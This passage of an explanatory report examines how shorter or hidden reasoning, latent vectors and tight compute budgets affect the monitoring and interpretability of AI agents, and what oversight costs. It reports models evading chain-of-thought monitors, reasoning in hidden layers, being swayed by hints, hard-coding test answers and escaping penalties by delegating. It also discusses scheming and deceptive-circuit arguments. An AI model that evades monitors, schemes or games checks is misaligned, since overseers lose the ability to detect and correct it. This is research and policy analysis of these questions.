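Some of the trained models were also easier to mislead. A remark about what doctors most often diagnose raised the rate of choosing the suggested answer by 25 percentage points in the original Olmo model and by 39 in the GLP version. Monitorability scores don't include this change, so an operator has to measure it separately.

### Why studies of length penalties disagree

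Lewis-Lim and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that reached different conclusions. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Their models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, perhaps because a program that counts words by looking for spaces would count few words in Chinese text. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks that penalised reasoning above a fixed length.

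These findings could all be right if the effect of shortening depends on how much of the original reasoning an observer needs. Suppose a model writes 4,000 tokens and spends 3,000 of them rechecking the same result. A penalty could remove those 3,000 tokens without hiding anything important, but further cuts would have to remove the reasoning steps themselves. Reasoning on toy tasks may contain little else to cut. This would fit Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that the loss of monitorability depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length.

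Whether a short chain of thought is enough also depends on what the monitor is checking for. A model can state in one sentence that it is following a user's preference, but it may need several paragraphs to explain a medical diagnosis.

OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor doesn't contradict the milder results either, because OpenAI compared models at different effort settings, whereas Lewis-Lim and colleagues retrained models to be brief. A model that reasons briefly because of its effort setting may leave out different things from one that has learned to leave out whatever doesn't improve its reward.

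However, the milder results may not apply to the agents that matter most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion weights, and a larger model can do more reasoning without writing it down. They also did not test agents on long tasks. They considered using SHADE-Arena, which gives agents hidden harmful objectives, but even models with 32 billion weights could not complete its tasks reliably enough.

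### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A developer can shorten the text much further by having the model do part of its reasoning without words. Normally, a model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, into a single token, then reads that token at the next step. This discards most of the information in the vector. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector back into itself and produces words only when it answers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two ways of training a model to do this. COCONUT gradually replaces written steps with vectors, while CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors.

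Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared these approaches using a small model with 1 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, it got 25.5% right with no reasoning, 61.9% with written reasoning and 55.5% with CODI. CODI's vectors therefore gave about four-fifths of the benefit of written reasoning in far fewer steps. On common-sense questions, the model did best with no reasoning.

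Ferreira and colleagues then trained the models to rely on hints and tested whether monitors could detect this. In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed that a model had relied on a hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A monitor reading a latent model's output has no such calculation to compare with the answer. On common-sense questions, written reasoning helped monitors much less, because the models could write plausible support for the hinted answer.

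A monitor that read the models' internal activity usually did best, whether the models reasoned in words or in vectors. But it was less reliable on unfamiliar common-sense questions. Its score there fell to 0.53 for one model that reasoned in vectors, compared with 0.76 for the model that reasoned in words. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well a model could be monitored depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written.

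A company that rents a model usually cannot see its internal activity, which seriously limits operators' use of this kind of monitor. Ferreira and colleagues also had to train the monitor on labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice a plan that nobody thought to test for.

Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma, a model that does part of its reasoning in vectors. It drafts a block of 256 tokens at once and revises the whole block several times, passing both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues measured its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between points that people can read. This depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret the vectors, but only 1.1 times if people can.

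The evidence mostly supports the lower figure. Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to a few likely tokens without hurting the model's performance, and most of those tokens were guesses at nearby words in the final text. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, although it wrote shorter chains of thought.

The model's final text can still leave out a necessary step. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, then replaced it, so the digit did not appear in the output. Engels and colleagues warn that models with other designs or more training could develop vectors that are much harder to interpret.

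DiffusionGemma is a mid-sized model, and it is disputed whether any frontier system uses hidden reasoning in this way. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had developed GPT-6 Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides some of its reasoning. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* identifies the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model processes a query several times without writing out each round. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but gave no details. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that OpenAI denies that Astra reasons in a hidden layer. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that it did not design the model to do so.

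If a frontier model used recurrent depth, its token count would be a poor guide to how much computation it uses, because processing a query four times takes more computation than processing it once, even if the model writes nothing in between.

### Controlling the chain of thought

A chain of thought is also poor evidence if the model can shape it to mislead a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of this ability that combines more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 models tested obeyed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had more control, but control decreased when models reasoned for longer. On this evidence, shorter reasoning would be easier for a model to manipulate, as well as less informative.

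OpenAI took the low scores as good news, but scores soon rose. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a proxy for being able to hide a plan, but a model that can follow one may be better able to hide a plan too.

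The document OpenAI published with Astra in September 2026 reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the document as saying that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Astra was usually harder to monitor even when the two models wrote the same amount.

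Astra could also evade monitoring by writing less. In one evaluation, it shortened its chain of thought when researchers merely told it that they were monitoring it. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only tool calls. An operator who looked only at token use would count the shorter output as more efficient.

OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Lower monitorability makes bad behaviour harder to detect, though it does not show that a model behaves worse. The problem may be growing. According to OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6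 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

It is unclear how much efforts to save computation contributed to this decline. Inc. Russia's report on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra lists the wish to reduce computing costs as one cause, alongside greater capability, changes in architecture and training methods. This account is second-hand, and the other causes might explain the decline by themselves.

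### Comparing a long and a short version

Before switching to a model or setting that reasons more briefly, an operator can test whether its reasoning is as easy to monitor as the current version's. The tests should cover behaviour that one sentence of reasoning could reveal, such as following a hint, and behaviour that takes longer to explain, such as rejecting an invoice. The operator should add the same misleading cues to both versions' tasks and show the same monitor only the reasoning from each. Some tests are worth repeating after telling the models that someone is monitoring them.

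A cue with no real effect will still seem, by chance, to have a positive effect on about half the questions, and the monitor will lose marks for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues ran each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the cue had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. Applying this method to a test of deliberate underperformance showed that an apparent fall in monitorability during training had come from noise.

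The break-even rule can then put a price on the loss. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and each case that the monitor misses costs $5,000. If the monitor catches 85% of cases with long reasoning and 60% with short reasoning, switching to short reasoning adds an expected loss of

0.25 × $5,000 ÷ 10,000 = $0.125

per task. Shorter reasoning is then worthwhile only if it saves more than 12.5 cents a task, even if both versions complete the same number of tasks correctly.

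## Judging what a tight computing budget does inside a model

Ferreira and colleagues found that an observer who can't follow a model's written reasoning may still learn something from its internal activity. A tight computing budget might make such monitoring harder by forcing a model to pack its knowledge so densely that nobody can make sense of it. It might also make the model safer by leaving no room for planning that the trainers would object to. Researchers have measured the first effect in small models, but the case for the second rests almost entirely on argument.

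### Packing features into too few dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether a text is in French. Models appear to represent features as directions in the space defined by the list of numbers that makes up their internal state. If the list has only two numbers, the model can store two features at right angles without interference between them. To store a third, it has to use directions that aren't all at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

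Suppose features A, B and C point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the model's state is the sum of their directions. To detect feature A, the model multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in A's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Features present | State | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
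|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the raw reading for B is −0.5, but removing negative values eliminates this interference. When A and B are both present, interference halves both readings, and when all three are present, the information is lost.

Packing is worthwhile when features are rare. If A, B and C are each present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, a model that packs all three goes wrong only when two or more coincide, which happens in 0.7% of inputs. A model that kept A and B at right angles and dropped C would go wrong on 5%. If each feature is present in half of inputs, both arrangements go wrong on half of them.

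The packed version is harder to interpret because neither of its numbers stands for just one thing. The first rises when A is present and falls when B or C is present, and the second rises for B and falls for C. In many layers of a language model, the numbers are the outputs of units called neurons, and most neurons also respond to several unrelated things.

The idea of superposition is older, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) believed their paper *Toy Models of Superposition* gave the first unambiguous demonstration of it in neural networks. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

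Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every neuron has a single meaning. If so, making a model narrow saves computation but also makes the model harder to interpret. They warned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks.

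### What later work has changed

Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, whereas Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, let features form during training on children's stories. Their small language model had 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer (one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model), but only the eight most active could fire at a time. The neurons specialised. For example, one responded to planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and another to mentions of loud noises.

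They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of these layers. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what each new neuron responded to. One new neuron responded to body parts, verbs that follow "they" and expressions of time. This is good evidence that squeezing the same computation into fewer neurons mixes features together.

Korznikov and colleagues measured readability by having a language model describe what makes a neuron fire, then use the description to predict whether the neuron fires on new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the specialised neurons and 60% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where guessing would score 50%. The ordinary model had 1,024 neurons per feed-forward layer. By a rough count, the model with specialised neurons does about four times as much multiplication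 in those layers as the ordinary one if the software skips silent neurons where it can, and eight times as much if it doesn't. Both models are small, with five layers, and the ratio could be quite different at a useful size.

Researchers have also developed tools meant to separate packed features after training. Korznikov and colleagues tested two of these tools in a case where they knew which neurons the tools should find. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, sparse autoencoders, which use only a layer's output, scored 0.47. Transcoders, which learn how the layer turns its input into its output, scored 0.71. An operator who uses such tools on a densely packed model may therefore see some features that the model does not contain.

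Packing also affects the connections between neurons. When features share neurons, a connection that is useful to one feature also links other, unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these accidental links a central obstacle to understanding a whole model. Researchers can already trace many of the steps behind a particular answer, but because of these links they may be able to explain why an agent approved one invoice and still be unable to predict what it will do with the next.

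### Models trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle from forming. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

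The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One model, for instance, needed only nine connections to close a quotation. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, another detected whether it was single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the quotation.

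Understanding a circuit also helped Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. One model kept track of nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model omit a closing bracket. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If prices rose in proportion, the task that agent B did for 40 cents would cost $40 to $400.

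A model with so few connections still needs so much computation mainly because modern chips get most of their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, which handle scattered numbers better. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think that even specially designed chips could not close the gap, because wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space on the chip.

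Work in 2026 has made sparse models look more readable, but not much more practical. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights. They switched a weight off, had a language model write a rule describing where the predictions changed, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, the rules held up for 9.6% of nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Most weights in the sparse models therefore still have no simple explanation.

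That pair of models came from a 2026 study by Drori, who joined a sparse core to a dense output stage. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this design sacrifices less capability than making the whole model sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists unstable training and difficulty scaling up as the main limitations of weight-sparse training. It also describes a milder method, which trains a model's attention heads to draw on only a few specific tokens and keeps performance close to the original model's.

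An operator who selects for economy wouldn't deploy a weight-sparse model, but such a model might still help them understand the one they do deploy. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. If this worked at scale, the operator would pay for the study only once. A $1 million study would add one cent per task for an agent that did 100 million tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the cost further by studying only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception.

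### Are smaller models easier to study?

Arguably, a tight computing budget makes models easier to understand, because smaller models have fewer parts. At one second per weight, a single machine would need about 32 years to test every weight in a model with 1 billion weights and 222 years for one with 7 billion. A small model can also run on the operator's own computer, where the operator can inspect its internal activity.

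But having fewer parts doesn't make each part easier to understand. Pythia-70m is a small model, with 70 million weights, yet Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably explain just 0.4% of the weights they sampled. In Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary models, the readability score rose from 57% to 67% as the number of neurons per layer rose from 256 to 8,192. Gao and colleagues found that making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its capability and its readability.

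How hard a small model is to understand depends on why it is small. If it does only one simple job, there is less to understand. But a small model that does the same work as a larger one probably uses fewer parts, each with more meanings. This could make it harder to explain completely, even if a monitor looking for one known signal still works well.

A simple mechanism can also behave unpredictably. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an essay on what training favours, gives the example of the 3n + 1 rule, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applied repeatedly, the rule takes 10 steps to get from 26 to 1, but 111 steps to get from 27 to 1. Someone can understand the rule without being able to tell in advance how long it will run. An operator who wants to know how an agent will behave on unusual inputs therefore still has to test it,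 even if its circuits are easy to read.

### The speed argument against scheming

Even if a model's circuits were easy to trace, somebody would have to find the ones involved in hidden planning, so it would be better if training removed such planning by itself. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the possibility that a model behaves well during training as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. One reason to doubt that training would produce a schemer is that scheming takes extra computation. An ordinary model only has to work out how to do the task, whereas a schemer must also work out what its trainers want to see and why going along with them serves its own goal. If both give the same answers, a penalty on computation should favour the ordinary model.

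*Scheming AIs* gives a related example of a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematical problem. If the model spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it earns no reward, and training will discourage such behaviour. Training under a tight limit similarly discourages any planning that takes time away from the task. But if the problem takes only four minutes, the model can spend the fifth on anything without losing reward.

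The extra work may also be tiny. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 unit of reward, and each unit of computation carries a penalty of 0.00001. A task that takes 10,000 units is then penalised 0.1. If a schemer needs 50 more units to remind itself to behave well, it loses another 0.0005. It can offset this by getting one more answer right in every 2,000, which is plausible if it attends closely to what its graders reward. It may not even need to repeat the reasoning, because it could reach the conclusion once and store it as a habit of doing what the trainers want.

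A penalty on computation also applies whatever the model uses the computation for. Considering whether an action is honest takes extra computation, so the penalty might discourage that too. And if the penalty covers only written reasoning, as with the length penalties in the previous section, a model can avoid it by planning without writing anything down.

Pressure for simplicity may favour scheming even where pressure for speed counts against it. In noughts and crosses, for example, pressure for simplicity favours a short program that finds a good move by looking ahead through up to 255,168 possible games. Pressure for speed favours a much longer program that stores the best move for each of the 5,478 possible positions and looks it up almost at once.

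A schemer might likewise have a simple goal and work out good behaviour from it when needed, while an honest model would have to store a detailed account of what its trainers want. Carlsmith thinks the difference in simplicity may be small. If the difference in speed is small too, neither is much help in predicting which kind of model training will produce.

Carlsmith points out that gradient descent can follow only improvements that come from tiny changes to the weights. This might make it hard for training to turn an ordinary model into a schemer. For the same reason, it might also be hard for training to turn a schemer back into an ordinary model just because the ordinary one would use slightly less computation.

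### Minimal circuits and search inside a model

If a small penalty is too weak, one could imagine the strongest possible one and accept only the smallest circuit that does the job. Here a circuit is any fixed arrangement of elementary operations. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger examined this idea in a post called *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*

A comment under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* summarises Hubinger's argument about the smallest circuit that solves a task. If, for some task, that circuit works by searching for actions that achieve an objective, then it is possible to construct another task for which the smallest circuit is deceptive. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore cannot guarantee honesty in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the smallest circuit would be deceptive on tasks that people actually set.

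*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* questions the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper, that training would favour search because a search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The essay argues that compactness is most valuable when computation is unlimited, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network that has limited memory and does a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 steps in sequence. Any computation the network uses to compare possible actions can't be used for a better direct response, so training may well produce a large collection of rules of thumb instead.

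The essay allows that search may still be worthwhile in some cases, such as randomly generated mazes, where no rule of thumb helps. It also says that a model without search might pursue goals the way a thermostat regulates temperature, so the absence of search would not rule out dangerous behaviour.

Several commenters object that the essay defines search too narrowly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people solve hard problems by using subproblems and analogies, and seldom compare many plans. A network could learn similar shortcuts and fit a general problem-solver into a modest budget. Another commenter doubts that rules of thumb alone could produce a printing press or a steam engine without very long trial and error. These objections seem strong for capable models, which must handle problems that were not in their training.

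The fixed budget also applies only to a single pass through the network. An agent that writes out a chain of thought makes one pass per token, so it can propose a plan, reject it and try another. Elaborate planning, like other long calculations, would then probably show up in the text, where a token budget would limit it.

An ordinary dense network runs through all its weights for every token, whether or not the task requires them. If a task requires only 60% of the network's capacity, using the other 40% for something else adds no computation. A penalty on computation therefore can't discourage hidden planning within a single pass unless the network can stop early.

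A smaller network would have less spare capacity, but superposition weakens this pressure too. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a model keeps A and B at right angles and adds a third feature that is present in only one input in 10,000. If the third feature's direction points diagonally away from both, interference occurs only when that feature coincides with A or B. With A and B each present in 5% of inputs, this happens about once in 100,000 inputs. A plan would take more than one feature, but if the model seldom used those features, they would be among the ones that interfere least with others. A small model is therefore more likely to lose something that it uses often but that adds little to its training reward than to lose a rare plan that never affects that reward.

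### Putting a price on thinking

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes another benefit of using less computation. It focuses on how far an agent goes in pursuit of its goal, more than on whether the agent deceives people. If designers specify a goal slightly wrongly, an agent that searches for the best possible plan may find an extreme one that exploits the mistake. An agent whose thinking uses up its own resources has a reason to stop at a plan that is good enough.

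The essay illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. A player may buy as many as they like but can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth *x*, another ticket adds (1 − *x*)² / 2 on average. The player should therefore stop once they hold a ticket worth at least 1 − √(2*c*), where *c* is the cost of a ticket.

| Cost per ticket | Stop at a ticket worth | Average number bought |
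|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 |

An agent comparing plans is in a similar position, except that it uses computation instead of money. It still aims for the highest total payoff, but the computation it uses to search counts against that payoff, so it settles for a plan that may not be the best. An agent might also switch itself off after finishing a task, since further thinking would only reduce its payoff.

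Developers can also apply such a penalty inside a network. In a method called adaptive computation time, the network calculates whether to continue, and training penalises each further step. Without this penalty, training would not reward a fixed-size network for stopping early.

The obvious weakness is that an agent may avoid the penalty on computation by having another machine do its thinking. The essay argues that even an imperfect penalty offers some protection, because an agent that accepts the first good enough plan may never consider delegating. But this protection weakens over time. If an agent has a 1% chance of starting to delegate at each step, the chance that it will have done so is 63% within 100 steps and 99% within 500, and once it has escaped the penalty, it has no reason to remain mild.

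A plan that is easy to find may also be harmful. The ticket example assumes good and bad plans are equally quick to find, but cheating is often the quickest way to satisfy a test. When the desktop model in Mane's trial wrote the expected value straight into the code, it probably needed less thought than fixing the fault would have. A tighter computing budget would make that shortcut more attractive. The essay describes a straightforward version of the proposal as unlikely to work reliably, and presents the idea as a direction for research.

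The most relevant experiment so far gives the idea little support. The agents in the Energy Society knew the charge for each token, but hardly changed how much they wrote when it fell. Nobody had trained them to respond to the charge, but stating it in the instructions is evidently not enough to make every agent think less.

### How to test the arguments

Carlsmith, Hubinger and the two essays argue from first principles. To test their claims, researchers could train small models to do useful work while concealing a planted goal, such as approving every invoice from one supplier when told that the auditors have gone home. They could then train copies of these models further on tasks that never mention the auditors, with a penalty on computation for only some copies. If the speed argument is right, the planted behaviour should become rarer in the penalised copies than in the others.

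The experiment would also need a harmless habit that takes about as much computation as the hidden goal, such as checking whether an invoice number is prime. If the penalty removed both, it would be discouraging wasted computation in general. If it removed only the harmless habit, that would count against the speed argument. Running the test on networks with different amounts of spare capacity would show whether the budget has to be tight to have any effect.

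Weight-sparse models would be useful here, even though they take more computation, because researchers could check whether the circuit for the planted goal was gone or just inactive. A planted goal may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself, so even a clear result would not settle what happens in ordinary training.

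## Setting a budget for oversight and keeping it under competition

Nobody has yet shown that a tight computing budget removes hidden goals from a model, so operators still have to check what their agents do. In the arithmetic market, accuracy collapsed when agents paid only for tokens, and a company that looks only at what its agents cost could similarly lose its oversight.

### What goes into the budget

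Here a run means one task that an agent carries out from start to finish. The costs of overseeing a million runs grow with different things:

| Cost | What it grows with |
|---|---|
| Safety classifiers and automated monitors | The number of runs and the amount of text to check in each |
| Human review | The number of alarms and the minutes spent on each |
| Delay | The number of runs held for checking and the length of the wait |
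| Wrongly blocked work | The number of harmless runs stopped and the value of each |
| Logging | The length of each record and the time the operator keeps it |
| Testing before release | The number of new versions, however often each one runs |

Operators who pay the monitorability tax, by choosing a model that reasons at greater length, should count that too.

Storing an agent's records costs far less than having a model read them. The 20-step agent described earlier leaves a record of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes of text. A million runs a day would produce 400 gigabytes, and keeping one day's records for a year would cost about $96, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. A monitor based on GPT-6 Astra that read each record once, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $1 a run, or $1 million a day. Many agents cost less than $1 a run, so operators have good reason to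 look for cheaper monitors.

### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

The best published figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They learn from artificial examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of inference and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 from ordinary users, or about 19 conversations. For an agent that costs 40 cents a task, a 23.7% increase is about 9.5 cents.

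In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the system more robust and then greatly reduced the computation it needed. In the table, a "serious vulnerability" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million test attempts | Users' requests refused |
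|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading requests and answers together made the system more robust but took 50% more computation. Cunningham and colleagues then added a smaller classifier, which used about a third as much computation as the larger one. It read all the traffic first and passed on about 10%. Together, the two classifiers use 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the larger one on everything. Newer models and more efficient software account for the rest of the fall to 27.8.

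The last step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes numbers Claude already calculates while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. For a model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the final decision depends on a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

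Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%. This fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. At that rate, classifiers would add less than half a cent to the 40-cent agent's cost per task.

In the newer comparison, refusals of harmless requests fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the first design to 0.05% with the final system. The announcement also reports a fall of 87%, but that is measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 study. The final system refuses about 140 more harmless requests per million than the version with two classifiers. If each blocked request would have been worth $10, the extra refusals lose $1,400 per million requests. On 40-cent tasks, the final system saves about $23,000 per million in computing, so the exchange still looks good.

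Robustness does not appear to have fallen, but the evidence that it improved is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If that system had been as vulnerable as the first design, they would have found about four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different versions of Claude.

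The testing took an estimated 1,736 hours, which would cost about $174,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. An operator with a million runs a day could recover this within a year by charging an extra 0.05 cents per run, while one with 1,000 runs a day would have to charge an extra 48 cents. Testing therefore gives large companies an advantage over small ones, unless the small ones can rely on tests that someone else has paid for. Automation may help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, by its own assessment, the company met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding weaknesses in its classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them.

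Other research suggests that probes can perform well for the computation they use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used them to find conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation. In a preliminary comparison on a single test set, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes did better than three larger language models, though all three are now old. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes use less computation than classifiers that read text and often detect a problem earlier.

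Probes that use little compute also detect only a narrow range of behaviour. Anthropic's probe detects help with weapons, so it would miss an agent approving a fraudulent invoice. Ferreira and colleagues found that probes can also be less reliable on unfamiliar questions. A company that rents a model depends on the provider to run the probes.

### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a company's agents make a million runs a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it raises

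- 100 × 0.9 = 90 true alarms,
- 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes about 840 hours, which is a day's work for 105 people. Only one alarm in 112 is real. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs, the reviews would take about 91 hours, or a day's work for 11 people, and one alarm in 12 would be real.

The cost of review hardly depends on how common harmful runs are. If only 1 run in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would still spend 834 hours a day but find 9 harmful runs instead of 90. At $60 an hour, the cost of finding each one would rise from about $560 to $5,560. An operator whose agents rarely cause harm therefore pays the most for each harmful run it finds, and will be the most tempted to stop reviewing.

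Adding a second check can reduce the cost of oversight. Suppose a cheap check costs 0.01 cents per run and a better one costs 2 cents. The operator sets the cheap check to flag runs readily, so that it sends 97% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones to the better check. The better check then examines about 50,000 runs instead of a million. It catches 93% of the harmful runs it receives and clears 98% of the harmless ones. Together, the two checks catch 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones.

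| Arrangement | Computing per day | Human review per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone, with 1% false alarms | $100 | $50,400 | $50,500 |
| Better check on every run, with 0.1% false alarms | $20,000 | $5,450 | $25,450 |
| Cheap check, then the better one | $1,100 | $5,450 | $6,550 |

All three arrangements catch 90 harmful runs a day. The prices and error rates are invented, but the share of runs passed on is close to the 5.5% in Anthropic's system. An operator who compared only computing costs would choose the cheap check alone, which has the highest total cost. Fewer false alarms also mean less waiting. If every flagged run waited two hours for a reviewer, and each hour of delay cost $1, delays would add about $20,000 a day with the cheap check alone and about $2,200 with the combination.

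Combining the two checks works only if the better one can distinguish runs that get similar scores from the one that uses less computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier agreed less than two classifiers did, and that averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. An operator may therefore gain more by adding a different kind of monitor than a second one of the same kind.

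Later checks can't catch a harmful run that the first one lets through, however they are arranged. In the example, 10 harmful runs a day get through, and random spot checks would rarely find them. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged runs a day, which would take another 83 hours, they would find a missed harmful run about once every 100 days. It takes much less work to plant harmful runs and count how many the monitor catches.

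### When reviewers can't keep up

Companies that can't hire enough reviewers have to give each piece of work less attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reads before the company accepts it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

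The company roughly reached its target. It also produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives the following picture:

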